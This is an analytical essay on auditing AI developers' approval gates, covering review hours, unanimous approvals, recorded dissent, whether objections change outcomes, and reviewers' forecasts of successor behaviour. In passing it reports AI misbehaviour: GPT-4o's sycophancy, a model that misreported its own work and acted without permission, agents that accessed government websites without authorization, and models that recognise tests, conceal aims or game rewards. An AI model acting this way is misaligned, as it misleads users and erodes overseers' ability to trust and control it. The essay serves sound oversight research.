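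The wait is meant to slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, but its effect even on this is modest. Häggström assumes that there will be six more generations of models before a loss of control and that all progress stops during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days of delay. But progress would not stop, because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, allow for this and estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

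The postponed training run is closer to an approval gate than the 14-day wait is, because a judgement can, at least in principle, change what happens next. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic could make the 14-day wait work the same way by naming who will examine the model during it and which findings would extend it.

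### When faster review is legitimate

OpenAI responded to the 2025 reports by saying that automated testing had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder. The argument has some force, because much safety testing consists of running thousands of prompts and scoring the answers, which computers can do overnight. A good tool reduces the hours a reviewer needs. If software reliably checks 300 of the 400 pages, a person needs 5 hours for the rest, so the ratio for the reviewer who recorded 5 hours rises from 0.25 to 1.

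Review would also speed up if people simply came to trust the AI. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) conclude from a literature review and 14 expert interviews that operators lose track of what agents have done and examine their output less critically as the agents prove useful. Growing trust and losing track would both reduce review hours, so the hours alone can't show which is responsible.

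An auditor could test whether a shorter review is legitimate by giving two groups the original material on older models whose serious flaws are now known. One group would work quickly with the new tools, and the other would work at the old pace without them. If the fast group finds at least as many flaws and raises no more false alarms, the shorter review is legitimate for flaws of that kind. Anthropic's retrospective test of its automated code reviewer doesn't provide this evidence, because it used bugs that had already got past the company's existing checks. It doesn't show whether the tool would catch the bugs that people normally find, so the result is a good reason to add the tool but not to cut human hours.

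Flaws found after approval are another possible source of evidence. Research from before AI agents does link attention to quality. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues in which participation in code review predicted the number of defects after release. But, as with approval rates, a developer builds too few models for this method to work on successors. It could get an answer much sooner by comparing the thousands of reviews of the code and experiments that go into its models.

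If a tool takes over routine checks and reviewers spend the time saved on harder questions, their total hours should stay roughly level. When total hours fall mainly near a launch date, the schedule is a likelier explanation than the tool. An auditor with logs of review hours can check this.

A tool built on the model that helped create the successor may share that model's blind spots. Roon, the OpenAI researcher, wrote that staff had "really no choice" but to ask another copy of the Astra model to read the first one's output. Two copies of a model are likely to miss many of the same errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviewers. Before a company accepts shorter human review because of such a tool, it should have people, or at least an unrelated model, recheck a random sample of what the tool has passed.

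## No recorded dissent

Reviewers can spend a lot of time on a candidate and still add little if they all repeat one person's opinion. A unanimous approval looks the same whether five people reached the same view separately or four of them followed the fifth. Over many reviews, though, the records should differ, because people who think independently sometimes disagree.

### How unlikely silence is

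Suppose five reviewers judge each candidate independently and each objects 20% of the time. The chance that nobody objects to a given candidate is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so a single unanimous approval is not unusual. The chance of ten unanimous approvals in a row is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000.

Now suppose that four of the reviewers always copy the fifth, who also objects 20% of the time. Each review then contains only one real judgement, so the chance of ten reviews without an objection is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. That is about 7,500 times the chance if all five judge independently. If these are the only two possibilities, an auditor who initially gave copying a 1% chance should be about 99% confident of it after ten reviews without an objection.

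This result depends heavily on how often reviewers would object if left to themselves:

| Chance that each reviewer objects | Ten silent reviews, five independent reviewers | Ten silent reviews, all following one leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 82% |
| 5% | 8% | 60% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 35% |
| 20% | 0.001% | 11% |

If reviewers object only 2% of the time, ten reviews without an objection are barely twice as likely with a leader as without one. The auditor can't tell which row applies from a record with no objections.

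The calculation also assumes that every candidate is equally controversial. Suppose instead that three candidates in four give nobody a reason to object, and that each reviewer has an 80% chance of objecting to the fourth. Each reviewer still works alone and objects 20% of the time overall, but ten silent reviews now happen about 6% of the time. Similarly, in a software experiment that Ghanem cites, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Long unanimity is therefore good evidence that the reviewers' judgements are correlated, but the cause could be a run of uncontroversial candidates.

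### When more agreement lowers confidence

Additional agreement should sometimes make people less confident. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. In one example, a police line-up, each witness tries to pick out a criminal from six people.

Drawing on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. Half of all suspects are guilty. But 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description, and in these each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If *n* witnesses all pick the suspect, then

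P(guilty) = (0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.99 × (0.52ⁿ + 0.13ⁿ) + 0.02 × 0.9ⁿ)

As *n* grows, 0.52ⁿ shrinks much faster than 0.9ⁿ, so the biased line-ups come to dominate the result:

| Witnesses who all pick the suspect | Chance that the suspect is guilty | Chance that the line-up was biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 3% |
| 3 | 94% | 9% |
| 5 | 88% | 24% |
| 10 | 59% | 83% |

Confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks after three witnesses agree and never reaches 95%. After ten agree, it is not much higher than the 50% it started at. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

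Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in most capital cases, acquitted any defendant whom every judge had voted to condemn. The researchers' model supports this rule, although they note that judges who confer are not fully independent.

At an approval gate, the equivalent of a biased line-up might be a safety test that the model recognised as a test, or a misleading summary that every reviewer read. But the line-up result applies to approvals only if honest reviewers would often object to sound models. Long agreement in the line-up is suspicious because honest witnesses miss a guilty suspect nearly half the time. If they picked a guilty suspect 90% of the time, as witnesses do in a biased line-up, confidence in the suspect's guilt would rise towards 99% as more witnesses agreed, and never fall. Competent reviewers may well agree nearly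 every time on whether to release a sound model, though they are much less likely to agree on all of the reasons.

### Same verdict, different reasons

The best public example of recorded dissent comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assesses whether the company's model Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative. Bowman and colleagues judged the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic published two critiques alongside the report, one from its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one from the outside evaluator METR. Both sets of reviewers saw evidence that the public could not, and both accepted the level of risk but doubted parts of the argument. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and they published without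 waiting for agreement.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised substantial objections. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might learn to conceal bad aims without ever reasoning about them in writing. METR also thought Anthropic had underestimated how much the model's awareness of being tested could distort the results.

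An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 and 3, largely because Anthropic revised its report in the meantime. A final record can therefore show little dissent for an innocent reason, which is that people settled most of their disagreements before anyone signed.

In 2026 METR began to publish its reviews both before and after such revisions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. After Anthropic revised that report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues, but it advises readers to use the original review. It also labels some objections as resolved by private correspondence, so readers can see that the objections existed and that new information resolved them. Approval gates could copy this practice to help auditors distinguish objections that somebody answered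 from those dropped without an answer.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk by automating research. METR (2026) called the evidence inadequate and said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. A register of only yes and no votes would show METR agreeing with Anthropic all three times.

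METR has a label for objections serious enough to overturn a conclusion, but did not use it in any of these reviews. That may just mean the risk was low. However, Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 reviews, which could discourage a reviewer from raising such an objection. The company didn't use the veto, and outsiders would probably have noticed if it had, because METR was free to say that it was reviewing the reports. METR wants future agreements to let Anthropic remove only sensitive information.

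Anthropic gave internal critics a formal role in the release of Opus 4.6. It says its stress-testing team critiqued the report on the model's dangerous capabilities, and that the report and the critique both went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. An auditor should ask for the first version of any such critique.

### Private judgements before discussion

Approval gates could measure dissent directly. Each reviewer writes down a verdict and the reasons for it before talking to colleagues or hearing what managers think. The company stores these judgements with the date and time, and an auditor later compares them with the signed record. The informative figure is the gap:

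gap = share of reviewers who object privately − share who object in the final record

If two reviewers out of five object in private and none does in the final record, the objection rate has dropped by 40 percentage points, and the auditor has to find out what changed their minds. If nobody objected in private either, the reviewers' silence is at least sincere. Private judgements also give the objection rate used in the unanimity calculation.

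Anthropic's handling of Opus 4.6 is a real example, although it involved a staff survey rather than a vote on release. The model had done so well on automated tests that the company could no longer use them to rule out dangerous research abilities. It relied mainly on its impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five individually, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

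Anthropic said the five had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found no reason to suspect strong pressure, but METR had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was fifteen negative answers and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

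The larger problem is that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other eleven may have misread the question too, but nobody asked them, so the corrections could only lower the apparent risk. A fairer procedure would question people from both groups and report the counts before and after. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the first answers in its safety report on the model, since outsiders would otherwise have seen only the final count of zero.

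For its 2025 review, METR tried a different check by asking to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to METR's questions and so could not simply repeat them. By publication, METR had managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview proves little, but an auditor could easily repeat the method on a larger scale.

Private judgements reveal pressure to conform much better than they reveal shared blind spots. If every reviewer relies on the same faulty test, they will agree in private too, and the gap will be zero. Ghanem points out that someone who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. Reviewers should therefore write down their judgements before they read any AI system's conclusion about the candidate.

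To measure shared blind spots, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which a checker misses the builder's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from an unrelated source. If reviewers miss 30% of the flaws in an AI system's work but 10% of comparable flaws from elsewhere, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean the reviewers fail independently of the system they are checking.

### What a formal channel yields

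The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has long had formal channels for staff dissent. An employee can refuse to concur with a document under review, or file a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already adopted. At the Palo Verde power station, an emergency diesel generator exploded during a test, leaving one reactor with a single backup generator. The licence allowed the reactor to run like this for 10 days, and the owner asked for 21 and then 62. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes how staff filed differing professional opinions against the agency's approval.

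The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes thousands of decisions a year, but staff use its two channels for formal objections only about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). At that rate, an AI developer that decided on four models a year would wait at least 50 years, on average, for its first formal objection. This overstates the wait, because most of the NRC's decisions are presumably more routine than the release of a powerful AI model. Still, even well-established channels yield few objections, partly because the agency encourages staff to settle disagreements informally first. The absence of formal objections is therefore weak evidence that everyone agreed.

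Some employees also avoid the channel. The NRC (2014) found that 15% of its staff would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion, a result it considered encouraging. But if five-person panels were drawn at random from that staff, 56% would include at least one unwilling person. An AI developer could run the same survey anonymously among its reviewers to help an auditor interpret a lack of recorded dissent.

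In March 2026 the NRC shortened both procedures. A refusal to concur used to take 59 business days to resolve, and the new target is 11 to 15. The target for a differing professional opinion fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. A quick procedure may encourage people to object, since objecting no longer holds up their colleagues' work for months, but it also leaves less time to investigate a difficult objection. The agency says it will be just as thorough and will spend more effort on the issues that matter most for safety, but it had tried the new process only twice when it announced the change. An AI developer with a launch date faces the same trade-off between encouraging objections and having time to investigate them.

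### Dissent outside the record

People who do not use the formal channel may express their disagreement elsewhere. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

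The article does not establish what share of staff hold these views, and people with serious worries are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. It also does not show that either company's gates have failed. The models in question have not been released to the public, so on that point the outcome so far is the one the doubters would have chosen. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Some of the concern is also public. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

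The most important records to check are those of the approvals these models have already received, for training and for use inside the company. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." An auditor with access to the files could check whether the reviewers recorded the same doubts that employees expressed elsewhere. If many employees have told a journalist that a model is too dangerous and none of the reviewers wrote anything similar, either the company chose reviewers who don't share the concern or the reviewers kept it to themselves. Anonymous interviews with the reviewers would help determine which.

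### Appointed critics

A company can guarantee a recorded objection by appointing a devil's advocate to argue against every candidate. Psychological research suggests that this is a poor substitute for real disagreement. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking in their groups than people who only played the part. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2002 that devil's advocates were also less effective than real dissenters at getting groups to look for information that contradicted their first preference. Perhaps people dismiss an argument more easily when they know that the speaker doesn't believe it. These were short discussions, however, and the difference may be smaller in a technical review that lasts weeks.

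A devil's advocate has to oppose a conclusion even when they agree with it, but a permanent team of critics need not have this weakness. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's stress-testing team checked the facts in the 2025 sabotage report and did its own analysis, and it was free to accept the report's conclusion.

When auditors count objections, they should leave out any that a reviewer made only because it was their assigned role. Otherwise a company could show an objection at every review even if none of its reviewers disagreed. The simplest check is to ask the reviewer privately, after the meeting, whether they would have approved the model.

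## Objections that never change the outcome

A reviewer can object, see the objection recorded, and still have no influence. If a developer records every objection but always goes ahead as planned, its records look healthier than records without dissent, but the outcomes are the same. This sign concerns E, how much a refusal changes what happens next. An auditor can check for it case by case, without knowing which successors were flawed.

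### Tracing an objection

The auditor lists every objection, including any that a reviewer later withdrew, and records four things about each:

1. what the reviewer objected to, when, and what would have satisfied them
2. who made the decision that followed, and the reason they gave
3. any material change, meaning a delay, restriction, retraining or cancellation that would not have happened without the objection
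4. whether the developer had already announced a launch date, booked the computing power or given the model to staff when the review began

The third item is the hardest, because it requires a judgement about what would have happened without the objection. The best evidence is the developer's written plan from the day before the objection. If the plan already included a three-week delay because chips were late, the objection did not cause the delay. The auditor should also decide beforehand how large a change must be to count. Otherwise, a developer could postpone each launch by a day and claim that every objection had an effect.

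If objections often change plans before a launch date is set but never afterwards, the schedule is probably determining the outcome. Late objections may also fail because they concern smaller problems, so the auditor should compare objections of similar seriousness.

Some objections are mistaken and should be overruled. If every objection stopped a model, each reviewer would have a veto, and sound models would be rejected along with flawed ones. The reasons for overruling objections therefore help show whether approval is empty. A new test that addresses the reviewer's concern is a good reason to proceed, but a reminder of the launch date doesn't answer the objection.

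### Counting the outcomes

The results of many reviews give a simple measure:

objection effect = share that go ahead unchanged without an objection − share that go ahead unchanged after one

"Unchanged" here must mean that there was no delay, restriction, retraining or cancellation, whatever the cause. Material changes can't occur without an objection, so counting only those would make the first share 100% by definition.

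Take an invented record of 40 reviews:

| | Went ahead unchanged | Changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an objection | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Without an objection | 31 | 1 | 32 |

The shares are 96.9% and 87.5%, so the objection effect is 9.4 percentage points. But the whole difference depends on two changed candidates. If those two changes had fallen on the 40 reviews at random, the chance that at least one would land among the eight with objections is

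1 − (32/40 × 31/39) = 36%

Chance alone would therefore produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time. With the same proportions in 200 reviews, it would do so about 3% of the time, but a developer that puts four successors a year through four gates would need over twelve years to complete that many.

The count can also mislead, however much data is collected. Candidates that draw objections probably have more flaws, so their developers would change them more often even if nobody read the objections.

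Tracing the eight cases could change an auditor's conclusions. Suppose a hardware fault caused the one delay that followed an objection, so that no objection changed the outcome. Suppose also that in three of the other seven cases the developer ran an extra test and showed that the reviewer was wrong. That leaves four objections that the developer overruled without answering, and an auditor should concentrate on those.

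### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of an ineffective warning comes from OpenAI, which ignored it. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

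Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday the sycophancy was clear, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

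In a trace, this counts as a warning followed by no material change. OpenAI later withdrew the update because of what it saw after the launch, so the withdrawal should not be credited to the testers. It is unclear whether they objected at all, since a tester can find a model odd without thinking the company should hold it back. An auditor who logged only formal objections would miss this case, so the log needs a separate category for such concerns.

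OpenAI's choice was understandable, since a company that stopped for every odd impression would hold back many sound updates. The bigger weakness was in its rules. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress. A tester who noticed such behaviour had little chance of stopping a launch, however good the evidence. OpenAI later promised to treat it as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good.

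### Refusals that changed something

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had been aiming to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers raised concerns about the model during internal testing. It was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is good evidence that the objections had an effect, because they came before the company cancelled a launch it had already planned.

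It doesn't show whether OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise, though. The promise matters when researchers' judgment differs from the test results, and here the two matched because Astra did badly on alignment tests.

The size of the change is also uncertain. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, describes a delay. Zeff describes a cancellation, after which OpenAI would work on the safety of future models that it expects to be even more capable. If one of those models were released soon after with the same faults, the refusal would have achieved very little. An auditor should therefore reopen the case when the next model comes up for approval.

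A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. Incidents prompted the pause, so it shows that the company can stop training, but not that a reviewer can make it stop.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced three delays, each affecting a different gate and each for its own reason. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passages on release and internal use.

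| Gate | What Anthropic did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to at least January | It wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment |
| Internal use | Delayed full deployment of a frontier model to staff and limited its use | It was still testing the model and strengthening its monitoring and controls |
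| Public release | Paused the general release of new frontier models | The classifiers that detect misuse were below the standard it wanted |

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the training delay. That makes the delay more impressive than a pause after an accident. But Amodei presents all three as decisions by the company and doesn't mention a reviewer who objected. They show that Anthropic can hold a model back, which is necessary for an objection to work, but not that an objection has worked.

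It is also hard to know what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later training stages anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the public statement as cover, someone would probably blow the whistle. The booking records for Anthropic's computers would show whether the delay was real. It was real if the company had reserved machines for a November run and then used them for something else.

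It is also unclear how much the decisions hurt Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. A refusal that investors reward is weaker evidence of what a company would do when refusing hurts it. Still, Anthropic could not have been sure of that reaction, and Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

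### Six weeks that delay danger by three days

Even a real delay may achieve little. Lifland reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate is so low because research continues with the existing models, as it would during the 14-day wait. When the run starts, it can use the results of that research, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

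The decision has a large effect on the candidate, which starts training six weeks late, but a small effect on when AI becomes dangerous. E measures only the effect on the candidate, so a gate could pass that test every time and barely delay dangerous AI.

Two to three days may be the wrong measure of success, however, because Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment. Using the six weeks to make the next model much safer would be worth a great deal, even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. If nothing improves, the delay gains only those two or three days. An auditor should record the purpose of each delay and check at the end whether the developer achieved it.

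### Drug approvals after a negative vote

Medicine has a much longer record of objections that a decision-maker may overrule. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug, can first ask a committee of outside experts to vote on it, but the vote does not bind the agency. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. Committees voted on a new drug at 219 of these meetings. Of those 219 votes, 149 were in favour, 66 were against and 4 were tied.

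| Date of the count | Approved after a positive vote | Approved after a negative vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 8 of 66 (12%) | 73 points |
| November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 63 points |

The later count leaves out eight votes because a second vote on the same drug replaced them. Among the drugs the FDA approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. So even when a negative vote did not stop a drug, a long delay usually followed. The FDA votes made a much larger difference than the 9.4 points in the invented AI record.

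The date of the count can change the result. After one year, the FDA had departed from its advisers on 30 new drugs and had been stricter or slower on 22 of them. By November 2022 it had departed from them on 25, and on 20 of those it had approved a drug they had voted against, so an agency that looked cautious in the first count looked permissive in the second. An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, covered 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA was stricter in 75% of disagreements, but according to Daval and colleagues, it followed decisions for only a year. An auditor of AI gates should count at two fixed dates, perhaps at the planned launch and six months later, because an objection that causes a short delay looks successful at the first date, but the delay may have ended by the second.

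The gap between positive and negative votes doesn't prove that the votes caused it. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may persuade the FDA or just predict its decision, or the FDA may set up the committee to favour the answer it wants. Interviewed in Harvard's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025), a researcher said recent ad hoc committees appeared to have intellectual conflicts of interest. An AI developer could similarly choose reviewers who seldom object to anything it cares about.

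FDA advisers voted that approval of two drugs, selinexor and olaparib, should wait for clinical trial results, but the agency approved both before the results arrived. The votes evidently changed very little in these two cases, whatever the average suggests.

The FDA also asked for advice less often, with committee meetings about new drugs falling from 26 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. Earlier research that Daval and colleagues cite found that the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The agency kept following the advice it received at about the same rate, so anyone who looked only at its response to votes would have missed the decline. It also rarely reconvened a committee before approving a drug that the committee had voted against. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets this as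 an attempt to protect the agency's reputation, but voting records can't establish a motive, and the expense of preparing meetings could also explain it. The lesson for AI gates is to report the objection effect together with the share of candidates that reviewers saw.

### Product gates that never stop a project

Negative votes at the FDA tend to precede refusals, but Robert Cooper, a business scholar who created Stage-Gate, a widely used product-development system, describes companies where reviews rarely stop a project. Managers are supposed to decide at each review, or gate, whether to continue a project or kill it, but in many of the firms Cooper investigated, nobody had ever intended to stop a project once it was under way. After the first approval, the later gates were little more than progress meetings.

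Cooper does not say how often the gates refused projects, but cites an estimate that only one in four projects that enter development succeeds commercially. If most projects are bad and the gates stop almost none, the gates are not working. A similar lack of refusals at an AI developer would be weaker evidence, since nobody knows what share of successors are flawed.

Cooper blames momentum, since the project is already in the budget, the company has spent money on it, executives support it and the team is enthusiastic. The same could easily be true of a successor whose developer has booked thousands of chips. Cooper's remedy is to release the people and money for the next stage at the gate itself. An AI developer could do the same by leaving the computing power for a training run unassigned until the reviewers approve the run. A refusal would then take effect without anyone cancelling anything.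 Expensive chips might stand idle during the review, although the developer could use them for smaller experiments.

Cooper has since moved towards easier approval. Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, advise managers to give a "Conditional Go" unless there is a good reason not to proceed, and to test the product as it advances. They argue that managers are bad at predicting success and that AI has made experiments cheap. They also warn of a "perpetual-go machine", in which projects keep advancing despite bad news, and suggest that managers watch live data and call a review when it worsens.

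Launching by default is reasonable for a product that a company can redesign after customers complain. It is much riskier for a successor that may already have helped train the next model by the time anyone notices a flaw. OpenAI roughly followed this default with GPT-4o when it asked whether testers' impressions were reason enough to withhold an update with good results. If the default had been to wait, the company would have had to find out what was bothering its testers before launching.

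### Models in use before approval

A refusal can also come too late to matter if people are already using the model for the purpose the gate is meant to control, which is called *bypass*. OpenAI's review process in 2025 included a small form of this. The company tested candidate models on some users after its safety checks but before deciding whether to launch, so those users had the sycophantic GPT-4o before anyone had approved its release.

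Access logs make it easy to measure how much use bypasses approval. Suppose staff and their agents give a new model 50,000 tasks in its first two months, and approval for internal use comes after the first 20,000. Then 40% of the tasks came before approval. A refusal at that point could prevent the other 30,000, but code from the first 20,000 may already be in the company's systems, and some of the model's output may be in the training data for its successor.

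Some early use is necessary, because reviewers can't learn how a model behaves unless somebody uses it. It was sensible for Anthropic to limit internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing, provided somebody had approved the limited use. That approval should name the users and permitted tasks and set an end date, after which access stops unless the reviewers renew it. Without an end date, reviewers who want to refuse have to take away a tool their colleagues have come to rely on.

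A refusal at one approval stage also leaves earlier approvals in place. If a company refused to release the models that worried the employees who spoke to Mills, its staff could still use those models.

Before the formal decision, an auditor could test whether refusal is still possible by asking the developer to withdraw the model from internal use for one day. If the developer replies that too much work depends on the model, it has in effect already approved the model.

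## Whether reviewers can predict how the successor will behave

Even reviewers with the power to stop a successor need some idea of what it will do. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes trust in an AI model as depending on the user's ability to forecast its behavior, and the same seems true of a reviewer who approves its release. Reviewers can be tested on this by having each one write down, before anyone knows the results, how likely the successor is to behave in certain ways, and later comparing these sealed forecasts with what it did.

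### How to run the test

Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), proposed that regulators test whether developers can predict how their models will behave. A developer submits a model with its test results. The regulator builds a second, more varied set of tests and describes them to the developer, who predicts whether the model will succeed at each one. The developer makes these predictions in a monitored environment where it can't run the new tests. If its yes-or-no answers are right little more than half the time, the developer probably doesn't understand how the first results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more testing or block the release.

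An approval gate could use the same procedure on its reviewers. Each reviewer would work alone, give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and submit them to someone outside the development team. An auditor could score forecasts from the training gate once the model exists, and forecasts from the release gate after a few weeks of public use.

Such forecasts can be specific. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) lists 11 predictions about models due out later that year, most with a threshold for refuting them. One is that Claude Opus 4.8 would score between 9 and 10 on a measure of safety calibration, and a score below 9 would refute it. The researchers promised to report every result, "win or lose", but they registered the predictions internally. A developer should use an outside registry, because it might be tempted to leave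 out the forecasts that turned out badly.

### Questions worth asking

A question about a successor's behavior is useful if a test can settle it and informed people could disagree about the answer. Whether the successor will ever refuse a request is too obvious to be worth asking, and no test can settle whether it would help with a coup in 2035.

The predecessor's results are a good guide for setting the threshold. Suppose the predecessor deceived users in 2% of test conversations, and the successor will be tested in 1,000 conversations. "Will it deceive users in more than 2.1%?" is a poor question, because a successor with the same tendency to deceive would exceed 2.1% about a third of the time by chance. It would exceed 3% only about 1% of the time, so 3% is a much better threshold.

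Training also adds noise. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems' judgement about experiments, includes 24 machine-learning experiments that researchers ran nine times each with different random seeds. The results varied so much that even a perfect forecaster would miss by at least a fifth of the typical change from one experiment to the next. Developers can't train a large model nine times to measure this variation, so it is safer to leave a wide margin around the predecessor's figure.

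The questions should also cover behaviour that could justify rejecting the model, and past incidents are a good source for them. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and built new tests from the failures. Reviewers could forecast how the next model will do on such tests. An earlier proposal, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, would make developers predict a model's outputs before they continue training it, with new prompts for every attempt. Reviewers need new prompts too, because they could otherwise answer from memory.

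### The Brier score and the skill score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *fᵢ* is the probability the reviewer gave on question *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Reviewers get the best expected score by giving their honest probabilities.

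The score depends on how hard the questions are, so the auditor needs something to compare it with. A natural baseline is that the successor behaves like its predecessor. To turn this into probabilities, the auditor can run the predecessor on the same tests several times. If it crosses a threshold in 3 runs out of 10, the baseline forecast is 0.3. Then

skill score = 1 − (reviewers' Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

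A positive skill score means the reviewers did better than the old figures, and a negative one means they did worse. Here is an invented example, in which reward gaming means earning a high score without doing the task as intended:

| Will the successor... | Reviewers | Baseline | Outcome | Reviewers' squared error | Baseline's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| solve over 70% of a set of hacking tasks? | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
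| deceive users in over 3% of conversations? | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| game the reward on over 5% of coding tasks? | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| refuse over 10% of harmless medical questions? | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.125** | **0.0575** |

The skill score is 1 − 0.125/0.0575, or about −1.2. The reviewers would have done better to copy the old figures.

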